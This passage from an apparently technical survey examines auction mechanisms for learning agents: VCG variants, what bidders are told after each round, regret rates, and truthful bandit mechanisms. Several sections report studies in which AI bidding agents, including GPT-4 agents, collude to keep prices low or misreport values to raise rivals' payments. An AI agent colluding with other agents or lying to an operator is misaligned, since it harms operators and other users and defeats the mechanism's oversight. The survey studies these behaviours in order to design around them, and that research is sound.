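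In the running example, a truck can carry furniture or appliances. Carrying appliances earns more but wears the truck out, so that after a year it has a 10% chance of breaking down each year. The best plan is to carry appliances for a year and then have the truck serviced. Servicing would be impossible without a mechanic, so the mechanic is worth the profit that would be lost by switching to the next-best plan.

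The operator solves the planning and allocation problems together and charges VCG payments. Describing a planning problem with 100 situations and 10 actions takes about 100,000 numbers, which is a lot but far fewer than the roughly 10^30 possible bundles of 100 resources. Dolgov and Durfee found optimal allocations within minutes for problems of that size.

The method assumes that the operator assigns resources once, before anyone acts, and that users affect each other only through those resources. Each agent also needs a model of its own situation, but many reinforcement learners, including the vehicle agents, learn which actions work without building one. The bid is compact, but it reveals how the user's business works as well as what it would pay. Dolgov and Durfee describe ways to encode the planning problem so that it reveals less, and to spread the computation among the agents.

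### Agents that compute the outcome together

The operator may not need the agents' private values if the agents do the calculations themselves. *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (Zhong and Angeli, 2025) proposes a distributed VCG mechanism in which the *N* agents solve the *N* + 1 optimization problems that VCG payments require by exchanging messages with their neighbours. The agents then tell the operator only the solutions and what those solutions cost them, and the operator works out the payments.

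This lets agents cheat in a new way, by pretending to have different values in different calculations. In ordinary VCG, an agent makes one report, and the operator uses it in every calculation. Suppose the 7-car's agent is honest in the calculation that includes everyone but claims a value of 1,000 in the one that leaves out the 10-car. The 10-car then pays 1,004 − 7 = 997 instead of 11 − 7 = 4. The 7-car's own payment doesn't change, because it depends only on what the others report.

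The 10-car's user would rather stay away than pay 997. Zhong and Angeli assume that agents like to harm others when they lose nothing by it, and show that in every equilibrium without random choices, only one agent takes part, and that agent decides the outcome alone.

Their remedy is to check that each agent behaves consistently. At every step, the agents also send the operator their current solution and the slope of their cost function at that point. A filter tests whether all the slopes from one agent could belong to a single convex (upward-curving) function, and the agent pays a penalty if they could not. An agent can still shift its reported costs by a constant in some calculations, but a second test limits the shift enough to keep joining worthwhile.

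Zhong and Angeli simulated four electric cars that coordinated their charging over a day. When one car's agent misreported costs to raise the others' payments, its own payoff fell faster than theirs. The proof requires smoothly curved costs, so it does not cover jobs that need a whole slot. It also assumes that agents choose their false cost functions in advance and avoid anything that might set off the filter. Zhong and Angeli leave for future work agents that adapt their lies while the calculation is running, as a learning agent is likely to do. The remedy also reduces the privacy that was the reason for distributing the calculation, since enough slopes reveal most of a cost function.

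### Jobs that need several items at once

The simplest way to limit messages is to sell each item in its own auction and accept only one bid per item. But the guarantees for simultaneous auctions in the previous section do not cover items that complement each other, such as two servers that a job needs at the same time.

For example, one user has a job worth 10 that needs both servers X and Y. Another has a job worth 6 that can run on either, and its agent bids 6 for each. In separate second-price auctions, the first user would have to pay 12 for the pair, so its agent bids nothing. The second user wins both servers for free and leaves one idle. Neither agent can gain by changing its bids, so welfare stays at 6 instead of 10. With 20 servers, the same job worth 6 could keep out a job worth almost 120 that needs all of them.

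Uncertainty can cause a loss even when nobody blocks a server. Suppose each server has its own rival, whose value is equally likely to be 3 or 8. If the first agent bids 5 for each server, it has a one-in-four chance of winning both and earning 4, but a one-in-two chance of paying 3 for only one, which is useless on its own. On average it loses 0.5, and no other pair of bids earns a profit. It therefore stays out, even though its job should run whenever both rivals' values are 3. A single bid of 10 for the pair would remove the risk of winning only one server.

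Such a bid is short, only a list of items and one number, but accepting such bids makes the operator's problem harder. Qiu and colleagues proved that adding many users who each want one particular bundle lowers the best guarantee with polynomial communication from 63% to 50% when the other users' values are fractionally subadditive, and from 50% to 33% when they are subadditive. These limits apply even if agents are honest. In the proof of the first result, each new user wants a full column in a grid of items, while each of the other users has a very long list of small sets of columns, any of which would satisfy it. If one set appears on all the lists, the operator can satisfy almost everyone, but finding that set takes exponential communication. Without it, the operator can satisfy only about half the demand.

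For divisible resources, a single bid for everything a user needs can be much less efficient than separate bids. Yang and Hajek give an example, worked out here for 100 links in a row. One user needs the same capacity on every link and values full capacity at 10. Each link also has a local user who values it at 1. Welfare is highest, at 100, if the local users get everything. When each user makes one bid under a slightly modified Kelly mechanism, the long-distance user gets 10/11 of every link and welfare is about 18. Any local bid that reduces the long-distance user's share of one link also reduces it on the other 99, so each local user relies on the others to pay. Together, the 100 local users bid only as much as one of them would have bid alone.

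## What bidders are told after each round

The operator decides what to tell the agents after each round. In the vehicle auction, each car learned whether it had won, what the price was and how busy the system was. An operator can reveal more or much less, and the choice affects how fast agents learn and sometimes which bids they settle on.

Suppose one slot is for sale in a first-price auction. The 7-car's agent can bid any whole number from 0 to 7, the highest rival bid is 4, and the 7-car wins ties. Its best bid would have been 4, which would have given it a utility of 3. The table shows which bids the agent can evaluate after the round.

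| What the operator reveals | If the agent won with 5 | If the agent lost with 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 5 to 7 | 0 to 3 |
| Price, to the winner only | 5 to 7 | 0 to 3 |
| Winning bid, to everyone | 5 to 7 | all |
| Lowest bid that would have won | all | all |
| All bids | all | all |

An agent in a first-price auction may be told only whether it won and what it pays. If it wins with a bid of 5, it knows that 6 and 7 would also have won and cost more, but not whether 4 would have been enough. If it loses with 3, it knows only that lower bids would have lost too. The price adds no information because a winner pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, a winner pays the highest rival bid, so it can work out what any other bid would have earned. A loser pays nothing, so it learns no more than it would in a first-price auction.

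Publishing the winning bid of a first-price auction gives new information only to the losers, since the winner already knows its own bid. Han, Zhou and Weissman (2020), in *Optimal No-regret Learning in Repeated First-price Auctions*, call this a curse, because an agent earns money only in the rounds where it learns nothing about its rivals. If an agent is told the lowest bid that would have won, it can work out how its other possible bids would have done. Publishing all bids doesn't help it do this any better, but it may show who bid what.

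An agent can also use each result to learn about jobs with other values. If it pays 5 to win, it earns 2 on a job worth 7 and would have earned 4 on a job worth 9. *Contextual Bandits with Cross-Learning* (Balseiro, Golrezaei and colleagues, 2018) presents algorithms that use this information. Their regret guarantee doesn't depend on how many different values a user's jobs can have, whereas the standard guarantee is ten times worse with 100 possible values than with one.

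### How feedback affects the speed of learning

An agent that sees only wins and losses has to try different bids to find out how often each one wins. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and the agent chooses among *k* evenly spaced bids. Rounding the ideal bid up to the next one on the list loses at most 1/*k* per round, or *T*/*k* over *T* rounds. The agent loses about another √(*kT*) while learning which of the *k* bids is best. These two losses are equal when *k* = *T*^(1/3), at *T*^(2/3) each. For a million rounds, the agent should use about 100 bids, and each loss is about 10,000.

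No algorithm can guarantee slower growth of regret when a bidder learns only whether it won, even if the bidder's value never changes. Han and colleagues point out that this follows from earlier work on pricing. They proved that regret can grow at only about √*T* if losers see the winning bid and the highest rival bid follows a fixed distribution.

Rivals that learn don't bid according to a fixed distribution. *Optimal cross-learning for contextual bandits with unknown context distributions* (Schneider and Zimmert, 2024) therefore lets rivals bid in any way and requires only the user's own values to follow a fixed distribution. When bidders are told only whether they won, the paper improves the best regret guarantee over *T* rounds from *T*^(3/4) to about *T*^(2/3), which nearly matches the theoretical limit.

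| Growth of regret | Total after a million rounds | Rounds until average regret falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| √*T* | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| *T*^(2/3) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| *T*^(3/4) | 31,600 | 100,000,000 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large. Han and colleagues' guarantee for randomly drawn values is √*T* multiplied by (log *T*)². With natural logarithms and equal constants, it would fall below *T*^(2/3) only after about 10^20 rounds. The rates show how regret grows, but simulations are a better guide to its size in a real market.

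When users learn a slot's value only by winning it, publishing just the winning bid slows their learning. A loser sees the bid it had to beat but not what the slot was worth, and a winner learns the value but not how much less it could have bid. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Role of Transparency in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Unknown Valuations* that regret in this setting grows as *T*^(2/3) when values and rival bids are drawn from a fixed distribution. If winners also learn the highest rival bid, the rate returns to √*T*.

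### Two learners that return to low bids

In Kolumbus and Nisan's first-price auctions, mean-based agents pushed each other up to the competitive price. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found the opposite with Q-learners. Two agents bid for an item worth 1 to each of them, choosing among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. Each agent usually makes the bid with the highest estimated long-run reward and sometimes tries another at random. After earning a reward *r*, it updates the estimate for the bid it made:

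new estimate = 0.95 × old estimate + 0.05 × (*r* + 0.99 × highest estimate)

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of each auction, each lasting a million rounds. In second-price auctions, both agents settled on 0.95, the highest bid allowed, and the operator collected 0.95 per round. In first-price auctions where the agents learned only whether they had won or lost, the operator collected an average of 0.24.

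The low bids survive because the agents' estimates go out of date. Suppose both agents have bid 0.3 for a long time. Each wins half the rounds and earns 0.35 per round on average, so its estimate for 0.3 is about 0.35 / (1 − 0.99) = 35. Then one agent tries bidding 0.35, wins every round and stays there. The other keeps losing, experiments, and eventually bids 0.35 as well. Each now earns only 0.325 per round on average, and its estimate for 0.35 falls towards 32.5. The first agent's estimate for 0.3 is still near 35, so it returns to 0.3. The second agent's estimate for 0.3 fell while it was losing, but can still end up above its estimate for 0.35. If both happen to return to 0.3 at about the same time, each earns 0.35 per round again.

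When the operator reveals the lowest winning bid, each agent can update all 19 estimates after every round. While both agents bid 0.35, a bid of 0.3 would always have lost, so its estimate moves towards 0 + 0.99 × 32.5 = 32.2. That is below the estimate of 32.5 for 0.35, so the agents no longer have a reason to switch to the lower bid. A bid of 0.4 would have won every round, so its estimate moves towards 0.6 + 32.2 = 32.8. The agents therefore raise their bids step by step. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's 500 simulations of this version, bids rose to nearly the competitive level.

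In a second-price auction, an agent that outbids its rival has no reason to lower its bid afterward, because its own bid doesn't set the price. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several other explanations for the difference between the two formats. In one test, they started both agents at bids of 0.4, and bids stayed low in the first-price auction but rose to the competitive level in the second-price auction.

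*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) calls this kind of mechanism "spontaneous coupling" and notes that monitoring plays only a limited role in it. The mechanism requires only that the agents be slow to recognize the value of competing, not that they watch or punish each other.

### The lowest winning bid when jobs differ in size

When Google moved its Ad Manager auctions from second-price to first-price rules in 2019, it also began telling buyers the lowest bid that would have won. In an auction for a single item, the winner learns the second-highest bid and the other bidders learn the highest. This minimum is harder to define when winners share limited capacity. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (Lahaie, Schaeffer and Zhou, 2025) studies this problem for advertising breaks in which several ads must fit into a limited time.

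The earlier server with 10 units of capacity has the same problem. Job A bids 10 for all 10 units, while jobs B and C bid 7 and 6 for 5 units each. B and C win with a combined 13. B could have won with 4 if C still bid 6, and C could have won with 3 if B still bid 7. But if both agents lower their bids to these amounts, the bids add up to only 7 and A wins. Lahaie and colleagues therefore look for sets of discounts and raises that would keep the allocation optimal even if every bidder applied them at once. In this example, the discounts for B and C could total at most 3 if A still bid 10.

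### Do other learners also bid low?

In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024) reproduced the low bids with the original agents, which start with very high estimates for every bid and therefore try many bids early on. When the estimates started at zero and the rate of experimentation stayed constant, the agents reached the competitive equilibrium. Agents that gave much less weight to future rewards also bid close to that equilibrium.

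Limited feedback can lead to low bids, but other algorithms usually reached equilibrium with it. Exp3 is a version of exponential weights for agents that see only their own results. If it earns 0.5 from a bid it makes one time in ten, it counts the reward as 5 to make up for the rounds in which it made other bids. Two Exp3 agents quickly reached equilibrium, and a Q-learner facing an Exp3 agent got there more slowly. Most other pairings also reached equilibrium, although two simple algorithms, UCB1 and ε-greedy, sometimes ended up with lower prices against certain Q-learners.

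Bichler and colleagues also found that low revenue is weak evidence of collusion. Many advertisers want the highest return per dollar spent rather than the highest profit. In equilibrium, such bidders pay less in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, even though they are competing.

Rawat (2023), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, varied ten factors at once for Q-learners with constant values, including whether they updated every estimate or only one. Averaged over all these settings, the auction format had a negligible effect on revenue, while the number of bidders had the largest effect, about 11% of average revenue. The format could still have a strong effect in particular settings, such as the one Banchio and Skrzypacz chose. With other learners, however, second-price auctions raised more revenue from contextual bandits, which adjust to the situation but don't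 plan ahead, and first-price auctions raised more from agents that pace their spending to fit a budget.

Language models can reason about past rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents bid in 300 first-price auctions for an item worth the same to both. After each round, the agents were told the lowest bid that would have won, and they could see their own results from the last 100 rounds. Fish and colleagues told both agents to maximize long-run profit and varied one clause of the instructions.

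| Reminder in the instructions | Average profit per agent, as a share of value | Operator's revenue, as a share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bids mean lower payments and higher profits | 11.5% | 77% |
| Higher bids are more likely to win | 0.6% | 99% |

The revenue figures follow from the profits because one of the two agents always wins. With the first reminder, agents often bid well below their value even though they had the information that made Q-learners compete. Fish and colleagues didn't run the auction without this information, so it is unclear whether the information raised or lowered the bids. GPT-4 is several generations old, but in a related experiment where agents set prices instead of bidding, the newer GPT-5.2 still charged prices about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

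### When feedback helps agents collude

Agents with a memory can also use feedback to keep each other in line. Suppose two agents both bid almost nothing for an item worth 1 and split the wins, and each will bid competitively forever if the other cheats. Cooperating earns 0.5 per round. Cheating earns nearly 1 once and almost nothing afterwards. If an agent values a reward in the next round at γ times a reward now, cooperating is better when

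0.5 / (1 − γ) ≥ 1

which means that γ must be at least 0.5. But each agent has to notice when the other cheats. If the operator publishes the bids, it notices at once. If it sees only wins and losses, it cannot tell whether it was outbid or lost a coin toss between equal bids.

Agents can avoid this problem by taking turns, because each then knows which rounds it should win. Banchio and Skrzypacz show that taking turns is especially easy in a second-price auction. The agent whose turn it is bids 0.95 and the other bids 0.05. An agent that won out of turn would pay 0.95 for an item worth 1, so it has almost nothing to gain by trying. In a first-price auction, taking turns requires γ to be at least about 0.62.

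Secrecy doesn't prevent collusion. The two refineries in the permit auction learned to keep prices low although they saw only how many permits each of them held. More feedback could still make collusion easier. Banchio and Skrzypacz, whose agents had no memory of earlier rounds, warn that users might switch to agents that remember recent bids once the operator reveals those bids.

One compromise is to tell each agent privately the lowest bid that would have won, without naming the rival who set it. The agent can then evaluate every bid it could have made, but it is harder to identify a cheat. This works less well with only two bidders, because that number is the other agent's bid.

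### Late, noisy and inflated reports

An agent whose results arrive 100 rounds late can run 100 copies of its learning algorithm in rotation, so that each copy has its last result before it bids again. Over a million rounds, each copy bids in 10,000. If regret grows as √*T*, each copy's regret is about 100, and the total is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 without the delay. Better methods may reduce this total, but a delay matters much more if rivals have changed their bidding by the time the results arrive.

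Random errors in reported payoffs slow learning in a similar way, though they average out over enough rounds. If the typical error doubles in size, an agent needs about four times as many rounds to tell which of two bids pays more.

*Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (Foscari, Tullii and Perchet, 2026) studies an operator that allocates the item honestly but misleads the losers about the winning bid. The operator draws a fake bid and tells them the higher of the fake bid and the real winning bid. The resulting errors always point in the same direction, so they don't average out. An agent that believes these reports overestimates the competition and tends to bid too much.

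For example, suppose the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. The 10-car's agent does best by bidding 5, which wins half the time and earns 2.5 on average. Now suppose the fake bids follow the same distribution. After learning from a long record of inflated reports, the agent estimates that a bid of *b* wins with probability (*b*/10)² instead of *b*/10. It then bids 6.67 and earns 2.22 on average, while its average payment rises from 2.5 to 4.44.

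An agent that knows how the operator draws the fake bids can correct for them. If half of the fake bids are 5 or less, only about half of the real bids of 5 or less are reported as 5 or less, so the agent counts each of these reports twice. Foscari and colleagues' algorithm combines this correction with a cautious method that uses only wins and losses. Its regret grows at a rate between √*T* and *T*^(2/3), depending on how often the fake bids are low enough to leave the real ones visible. If the agent doesn't know how the operator draws the fake bids, it can still ignore the reports and learn from its wins and losses, which are genuine.

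### Many agents reacting to one old number

A public load signal can cause trouble even when it is honest. Suppose a server works best with 50 jobs per round but has been getting 70. The operator announces the load, and the agents react so that

next load = current load − *s* × (announced load − 50)

where *s* is the share of the announced gap that they correct together. The table starts after two rounds with 70 jobs and compares a fresh announcement with one that is a round out of date.

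| Round | Fresh number, *s* = 1 | Old number, *s* = 1 | Old number, *s* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| 4 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 30 | 56 |
| 6 | 50 | 50 | 54 |
| 7 | 50 | 70 | 52 |
| 8 | 50 | 70 | 51 |

If the reported load is current, the agents correct the imbalance in one step. If it is out of date, they keep leaving after the server has already emptied and returning after it has filled up, so the load cycles between 30 and 70 forever. The load settles if they correct only a quarter of the gap each round. Older reports require smaller corrections. For the load to settle, *s*, the share of the gap corrected each round, must be below 1 when the report is one round old, below about 0.62 at two rounds and below about 0.15 at ten.

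The cycle can arise even when every agent acts reasonably. To remove 20 jobs out of 70, each agent could wait with a probability of 20/70, or 29%. That is right if the load figure is current, but for the old figure in the table, 7% would be better. An agent acting for its own user, however, has no reason to choose the probability that keeps the load steady. It has an incentive to predict the cycle and send its job when the server is empty. If a few agents learn to do this, they smooth the load by filling the quiet rounds, but if they all learn it at once, those rounds become the new peaks.

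An auction keeps the server from overloading because the operator admits only as many jobs as fit, but slots still sit idle when too many agents wait. The operator could send the load figure to different groups of agents at different times so they don't all react at once. In the vehicle auction, each bid already includes the job's deadline, so the operator could also keep a losing bid and re-enter it when a slot opens. The car then wouldn't have to use an old load figure to guess when to return.

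## When the values themselves must be learned

Prices and load figures help an agent choose its bid, but they don't show what a slot is worth to its user. A user who underestimates a slot, like the 7-car's user in the first section, can keep losing with honest bids and never learn its true value. The operator could fix this by giving every car some trial slots, but if bids influence who gets the trials, agents have a new reason to lie.

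### How a bid can shape what the operator learns

Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008), in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, studied this conflict in online advertising. Advertisers know what a click is worth to them, but nobody knows how often people will click each ad. Each advertiser bids once. In every round, the operator shows one ad and sees whether it gets a click. Advertisers pay after the last round.

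The same problem arises if two cars compete for one slot and nobody knows how often the server will finish their jobs on time. Suppose it finishes half of the 10-car's jobs on time and 80% of the 7-car's. A slot is then worth an average of 5 per round to the 10-car and 5.6 to the 7-car. A common learning rule, UCB (upper confidence bound), multiplies each car's bid by an optimistic estimate of its success rate and picks the car with the highest result. The estimate is more optimistic for cars with few trials, so a car that was unlucky early on gets another chance.

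Suppose the server happens to finish only 40% of the 7-car's first few jobs. If both bids are honest, the operator will test the 7-car again and correct the estimate. But if the 10-car's agent bids 20, the 10-car's score stays around 10. The 7-car's score can't exceed 7, even with an assumed success rate of 100%, so the operator never tests it again. If the operator charges the 10-car's user the 7-car's estimated value, 7 × 0.4 = 2.8, that user gains 2.2 per round from the lie. Welfare falls by 0.6 per round.

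A different payment rule can't easily fix this. To calculate a truthful payment, the operator must know how many of the 10-car's jobs would have succeeded if its agent had bid less. In that case, the 7-car would have had the slot in some rounds, and its results, which the operator never saw, would have changed the operator's later choices. Babaioff and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a deterministic truthful rule for two bidders must ignore the bids in every round whose result can affect later choices.

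The standard remedy is to fix the number of trial rounds in advance. The cars take turns for free during the trial, and the operator then gives all remaining rounds to the car with the highest bid multiplied by its measured success rate. With accurate measurements, the car that bids 7 wins with a score of 5.6 against 5. It pays 5/0.8 = 6.25 per finished job, the lowest bid that would still have won. Bids no longer affect the measurements, so each car does best by bidding honestly, as in a second-price auction.

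Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and the operator uses *m* of *T* rounds for these trials. The trials can lose up to about *m* in value. They leave errors of about 1/√*m* in the estimates, so a wrong choice can lose another *T*/√*m*. The two losses are equal when *m* = *T*^(2/3). For a million rounds, this gives 10,000 trial rounds and a total loss of about 10,000, ignoring constants. If lying were not a concern, a learner would lose only about √*T*, or 1,000.

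The difference is even larger when one bidder is clearly the best. An ordinary learner soon stops testing the others, and its loss grows only as log *T*, which is about 14 for a million rounds before constants. A truthful rule has to finish its trials anyway. If it keeps its worst-case loss near *T*^(2/3), it loses almost that much in these easy cases too. (With more than two bidders, the proof also assumes that one agent's bid never moves a slot between two other agents.)

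### Ways around the bound

An operator can do better by using some randomness. In *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010), the operator occasionally replaces a bid with a lower random one and then pays the bidder a large refund. On average, the lowered bids supply the missing information about what would have happened had the bidder bid less. Welfare losses fall to about √*T*, and honest bidding gives the best expected payoff whatever the results of the jobs.

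The drawback is the size of the refunds. If the operator lowers a bid 1% of the time, a refund has to be roughly 100 times the bid, or about 1,000 per finished job for a bid of 10. Each agent bids only once for all *T* rounds, so an agent that learns from its payoffs would need many complete runs for these refunds to average out.

Another option is to accept a small incentive to lie. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026) studies a platform that buys from producers with private costs and must learn what each producer's work is worth. The paper's "frozen-payment" rule estimates payments from early trials that ignore bids, but keeps learning which producer to choose. Under a condition on how clearly the best choices stand out, a producer can gain at most about *T*^(−1/4) per round by lying.

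| Rule | Welfare loss over a million rounds | Incentive to be honest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UCB | 1,000 if bids are honest | not guaranteed |
| Fixed trials, then one choice | 10,000 | honesty always best |
| Randomly lowered bids with refunds | 1,000 | honesty best on average |
| Frozen payments | 1,000 if bids are honest | lying gains at most 0.03 per round |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. A gain of only 0.03 per round adds up to about 32,000 over a million rounds, more than the 10,000 that the system loses by requiring exact truthfulness. The welfare guarantee assumes that agents don't look for this gain, but an agent built to search for small advantages has a reason to.

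The operator can also decide in advance which differences between bidders' values are too small to matter. *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (2017) takes this approach, and its losses over *T* rounds grow only as log *T*. But these exclude losses from choosing a bidder whose value is within the ignored difference of the best. If the operator ignores differences of up to 0.1, the excluded losses could reach 100,000 over a million rounds.

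### VCG when only the users see the results

An advertising platform can count clicks, but an operator often can't see how useful a slot was. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) considers customers of a cloud service who discover the value of a service level by using it. After each round, the customers' agents report how well it went, and they can lie each time, for example by accepting losses now to get better allocations later.

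The algorithm, VCG-Learn, repeats two phases:

1. **Trials.** Every agent tries every possible allocation at least once, pays nothing and reports the result.
2. **Use.** The operator repeatedly chooses the allocation with the highest estimated welfare and charges estimated VCG payments.

The second phase gets longer with each repetition. If one set of trials takes 10 rounds, about 3% of the first million rounds are free trials.

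The payments depend on how the operator treats uncertainty. Suppose it has estimated the four cars' values as 10, 7, 4 and 2, each with a possible error of 1, and allocates two slots. The 10-car should pay what the others would get without it minus what they get now, which is (7 + 4) − 7 = 4. A cautious operator uses high estimates for the first amount and a low estimate for the second, and charges (8 + 5) − 6 = 7. Doing the reverse favours the car and gives a price of (6 + 3) − 8 = 1. If the possible error were 2, that price would be (5 + 2) − 9 = −2, and the operator would pay the car to take the slot.

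Kandasamy and colleagues measure how far welfare, the agents' total utility, and the operator's profit fall short of what VCG would achieve if everyone knew the values. They prove that no algorithm can keep all three losses below the order of *T*^(2/3), even if every agent is honest. The difficulty is setting the prices. To charge the 10-car correctly for a single slot, the operator has to know what the slot is worth to the 7-car, which it can learn only by sometimes giving the 7-car the slot. An operator that cared only about welfare could stop these tests once it was sure which car should win.

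VCG-Learn matches the *T*^(2/3) rate. In its more secure version, which learns only from the trials, an agent's total gain from lying also grows no faster than *T*^(2/3), whatever the others do. The average gain per round therefore approaches zero, but the constants in the bound are large. For ten agents competing for one item, with a noise level of 0.5 in their results, the bound after a million rounds is about 0.41 per round, on a scale where values lie between 0 and 1. The real gain may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

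The other version learns from every round. In a simulation with ten agents and 3,000 rounds, it came closer to ordinary VCG on every measure. But its protection against lying holds only if the other agents' reports are stationary, meaning that each allocation always leads to reports from the same probability distribution. Reports from agents that are still changing their strategies don't meet this condition.

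Users who already know their values can submit them at the start instead. In the more secure version, honest bids are then exactly optimal, and if the operator also sets prices in the agents' favour, an honest user never ends up with a loss.

### When today's allocation changes tomorrow's values

Kandasamy's group assumed that values stay fixed, but a long job that starts now can keep later jobs waiting. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) models this as a Markov decision process in which the operator's allocations affect the future state of the market and the auction never restarts.

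Suppose the 10-car's jobs occupy the only slot for two rounds and the 7-car's jobs for one, and both cars always have another job waiting. An auction that looks only at the current job picks the 10-car, which gains 5 per round. Always serving the 7-car yields 7 per round. Dynamic VCG chooses this policy and charges

payment per round = best long-run average for the others without this agent − their average now

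Without the 7-car, the 10-car would gain 5 per round, so the 7-car pays 5.

If the operator knows the state probabilities and the agents report their values in advance, this rule is truthful and efficient, and no honest user loses by taking part. Otherwise the operator has to estimate the probabilities of moving between states, every agent's value in each state under each allocation, and its own benefit. It learns in episodes of increasing length:

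1. It introduces a new policy and charges nothing while the system adjusts to it.
2. It continues the policy at a fixed price per round and collects the agents' reports.
3. It updates its estimates, then calculates a new policy and new prices.

To price each agent's presence, the operator also has to evaluate the best policy without that agent, even though it never runs that policy. It gathers the data it needs by giving every possible allocation a minimum probability in every state. The standard version estimates prices high, which favours the operator.

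Leon and Etesami prove three approximate guarantees, which hold with high probability:

- **Efficiency:** if everyone is honest, average welfare ends up within a small chosen distance of the optimum.
- **Participation:** an honest user's long-run average utility is at least zero, whatever the others do.
- **Truthfulness:** an agent's average gain from lying disappears in the long run, provided that the others' reports are stationary.

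The last condition again excludes rivals that are still learning. The proofs also assume that the system can move from any state to any other in a single round. A server with a long queue violates this assumption because it can't clear the queue in one round.

The forced trials never stop, so they cause each bidder a permanent average loss on the order of a chosen number ε. Leon and Etesami suggest setting ε to about *T*^(−1/3) and conclude that total losses then grow as *T*^(2/3). But a smaller ε allows fewer trials, and their bound rises as trials become rarer. If the minimum trial frequency shrinks in proportion to ε, the same formula gives *T*^(7/9), or about 46,000 for a million rounds instead of 10,000. Setting ε to *T*^(−1/4) would reduce this to about 32,000.

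### A bank between the bidders and the operator

*An Enhanced Dual-Currency VCG Auction Mechanism for Resource Allocation in IoV* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an auction for the "Internet of Vehicles". An operator divides bandwidth, computing power and storage among bidding firms that provide services such as navigation or assisted driving. The firms may not be able to state what these resources are worth to them, and they don't want to reveal their business data to the operator.

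The auction uses a currency based on the "value of information". Here, this means the utility a firm can expect when the operator maximizes welfare. A neutral bank sees each firm's past profits and customer satisfaction, and runs the currency as follows:

1. The bank predicts the firms' total utility and creates that much currency.
2. Each firm bids in the currency and borrows a share of it in proportion to its bid.
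3. The operator chooses the allocation with the highest estimated welfare. If the bids add up to more than this welfare, it adds random noise to the allocation.
4. The bank charges each firm a tax in real money.
5. The bank and the operator update their estimates.

The tax has two parts, and a factor α converts utility into money:

tax = α × (loss the firm causes the others + difference between its loan and its estimated utility)

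The first part is the VCG payment, and the second, the "interest", penalizes inaccurate bids. Suppose three firms have utilities of 10, 7 and 4 under the best allocation, so the bank creates 21 units of currency. If all three bid honestly, each loan equals the firm's utility and nobody pays interest. If the third firm bids 8 instead of 4, it borrows 21 × 8/25 = 6.72 and pays interest on the 2.72 by which the loan exceeds its utility. The bids now total 25, which is 4 more than estimated welfare, so the operator also adds noise. As written, the formula would add noise with a standard deviation of 1.33 to shares that lie between 0 and 1, which would make the allocation almost random.

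Both the bank and the operator learn with neural networks. The operator has one network for each firm, which adjusts that firm's share of each resource by up to 30% per round. To keep the networks small, each one takes as input only its own firm's share and the average of the other firms' shares. The bank's networks evaluate the adjustments and estimate what welfare would be without each firm.

### Is honesty a dominant strategy?

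Wang and colleagues claim that honest bidding is best whatever the other firms do. The first part of their proof assumes that the others are honest, which can only show that honesty is an equilibrium. The second part drops this assumption but finds that the bid with the lowest interest is

own utility × (sum of the others' bids) / (sum of the others' utilities)

This bid depends on what the others do. If the second and third firms bid 3.5 and 2, half their utilities, an honest bid of 10 gives the first firm a loan of 13.5, with interest to pay on 3.5. A bid of 5 gives it a loan of exactly 10 with no interest, so honesty is not a dominant strategy.

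There is a similar gap in the argument that firms that collude on their bids can avoid interest only by bidding honestly. This is true if at least one firm outside the group is honest. But if all firms join, they can all bid the same fraction of their utilities and pay no interest. This may not damage the allocation, but it contradicts the claim that the honest solution is unique. The argument also depends on each colluding firm minimizing its own interest, although one firm could accept a higher tax if its partners compensated it.

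The proof also assumes that the estimates are unbiased and don't depend on the bids, but the networks that choose the allocation learn from a reward equal to the sum of the bids. A firm could bid high after allocations that favour it and teach the operator to repeat them, much as the 10-car used a high bid to control what the operator learned about the 7-car. Firms may also have a reason to give the bank false profit figures. If the bank's estimates were already correct, the operator could choose the best allocation without any bids.

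The simulations are more encouraging. With 10 to 50 firms and 500 rounds, the auction came closer to optimal welfare than a VCG auction that divided each resource into 20 units. It also required less communication from each firm, with 500 numbers sent over the whole run, compared with 8,000 for VCG with 20 units per resource and a million with 100 units. These counts exclude the training data that pass between the bank and the operator. A larger learning method, whose networks took every firm's share as input, reached somewhat higher welfare but learned more slowly.

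In a test with five firms, one firm first overbid and then underbid, and it never earned more than it had with honest bids. In another test, two of the five firms shared an agent that maximized their joint profit, and this agent learned to bid honestly. When Wang and colleagues removed the interest, the pair learned to collude at the expense of total welfare. So the interest prevented one kind of manipulation, but the tests didn't cover a coalition of all five firms.

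### Learning from choices instead of reports

An operator could also watch how agents respond to different rules instead of asking about their values. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences*, do this with a method economists developed to study shoppers. A shopper who buys tea when coffee is cheaper, and coffee when tea is cheaper, can't have a fixed preference for one of them or be looking for the lowest price. Other patterns are consistent with stable preferences, even if nobody knows what those preferences are.

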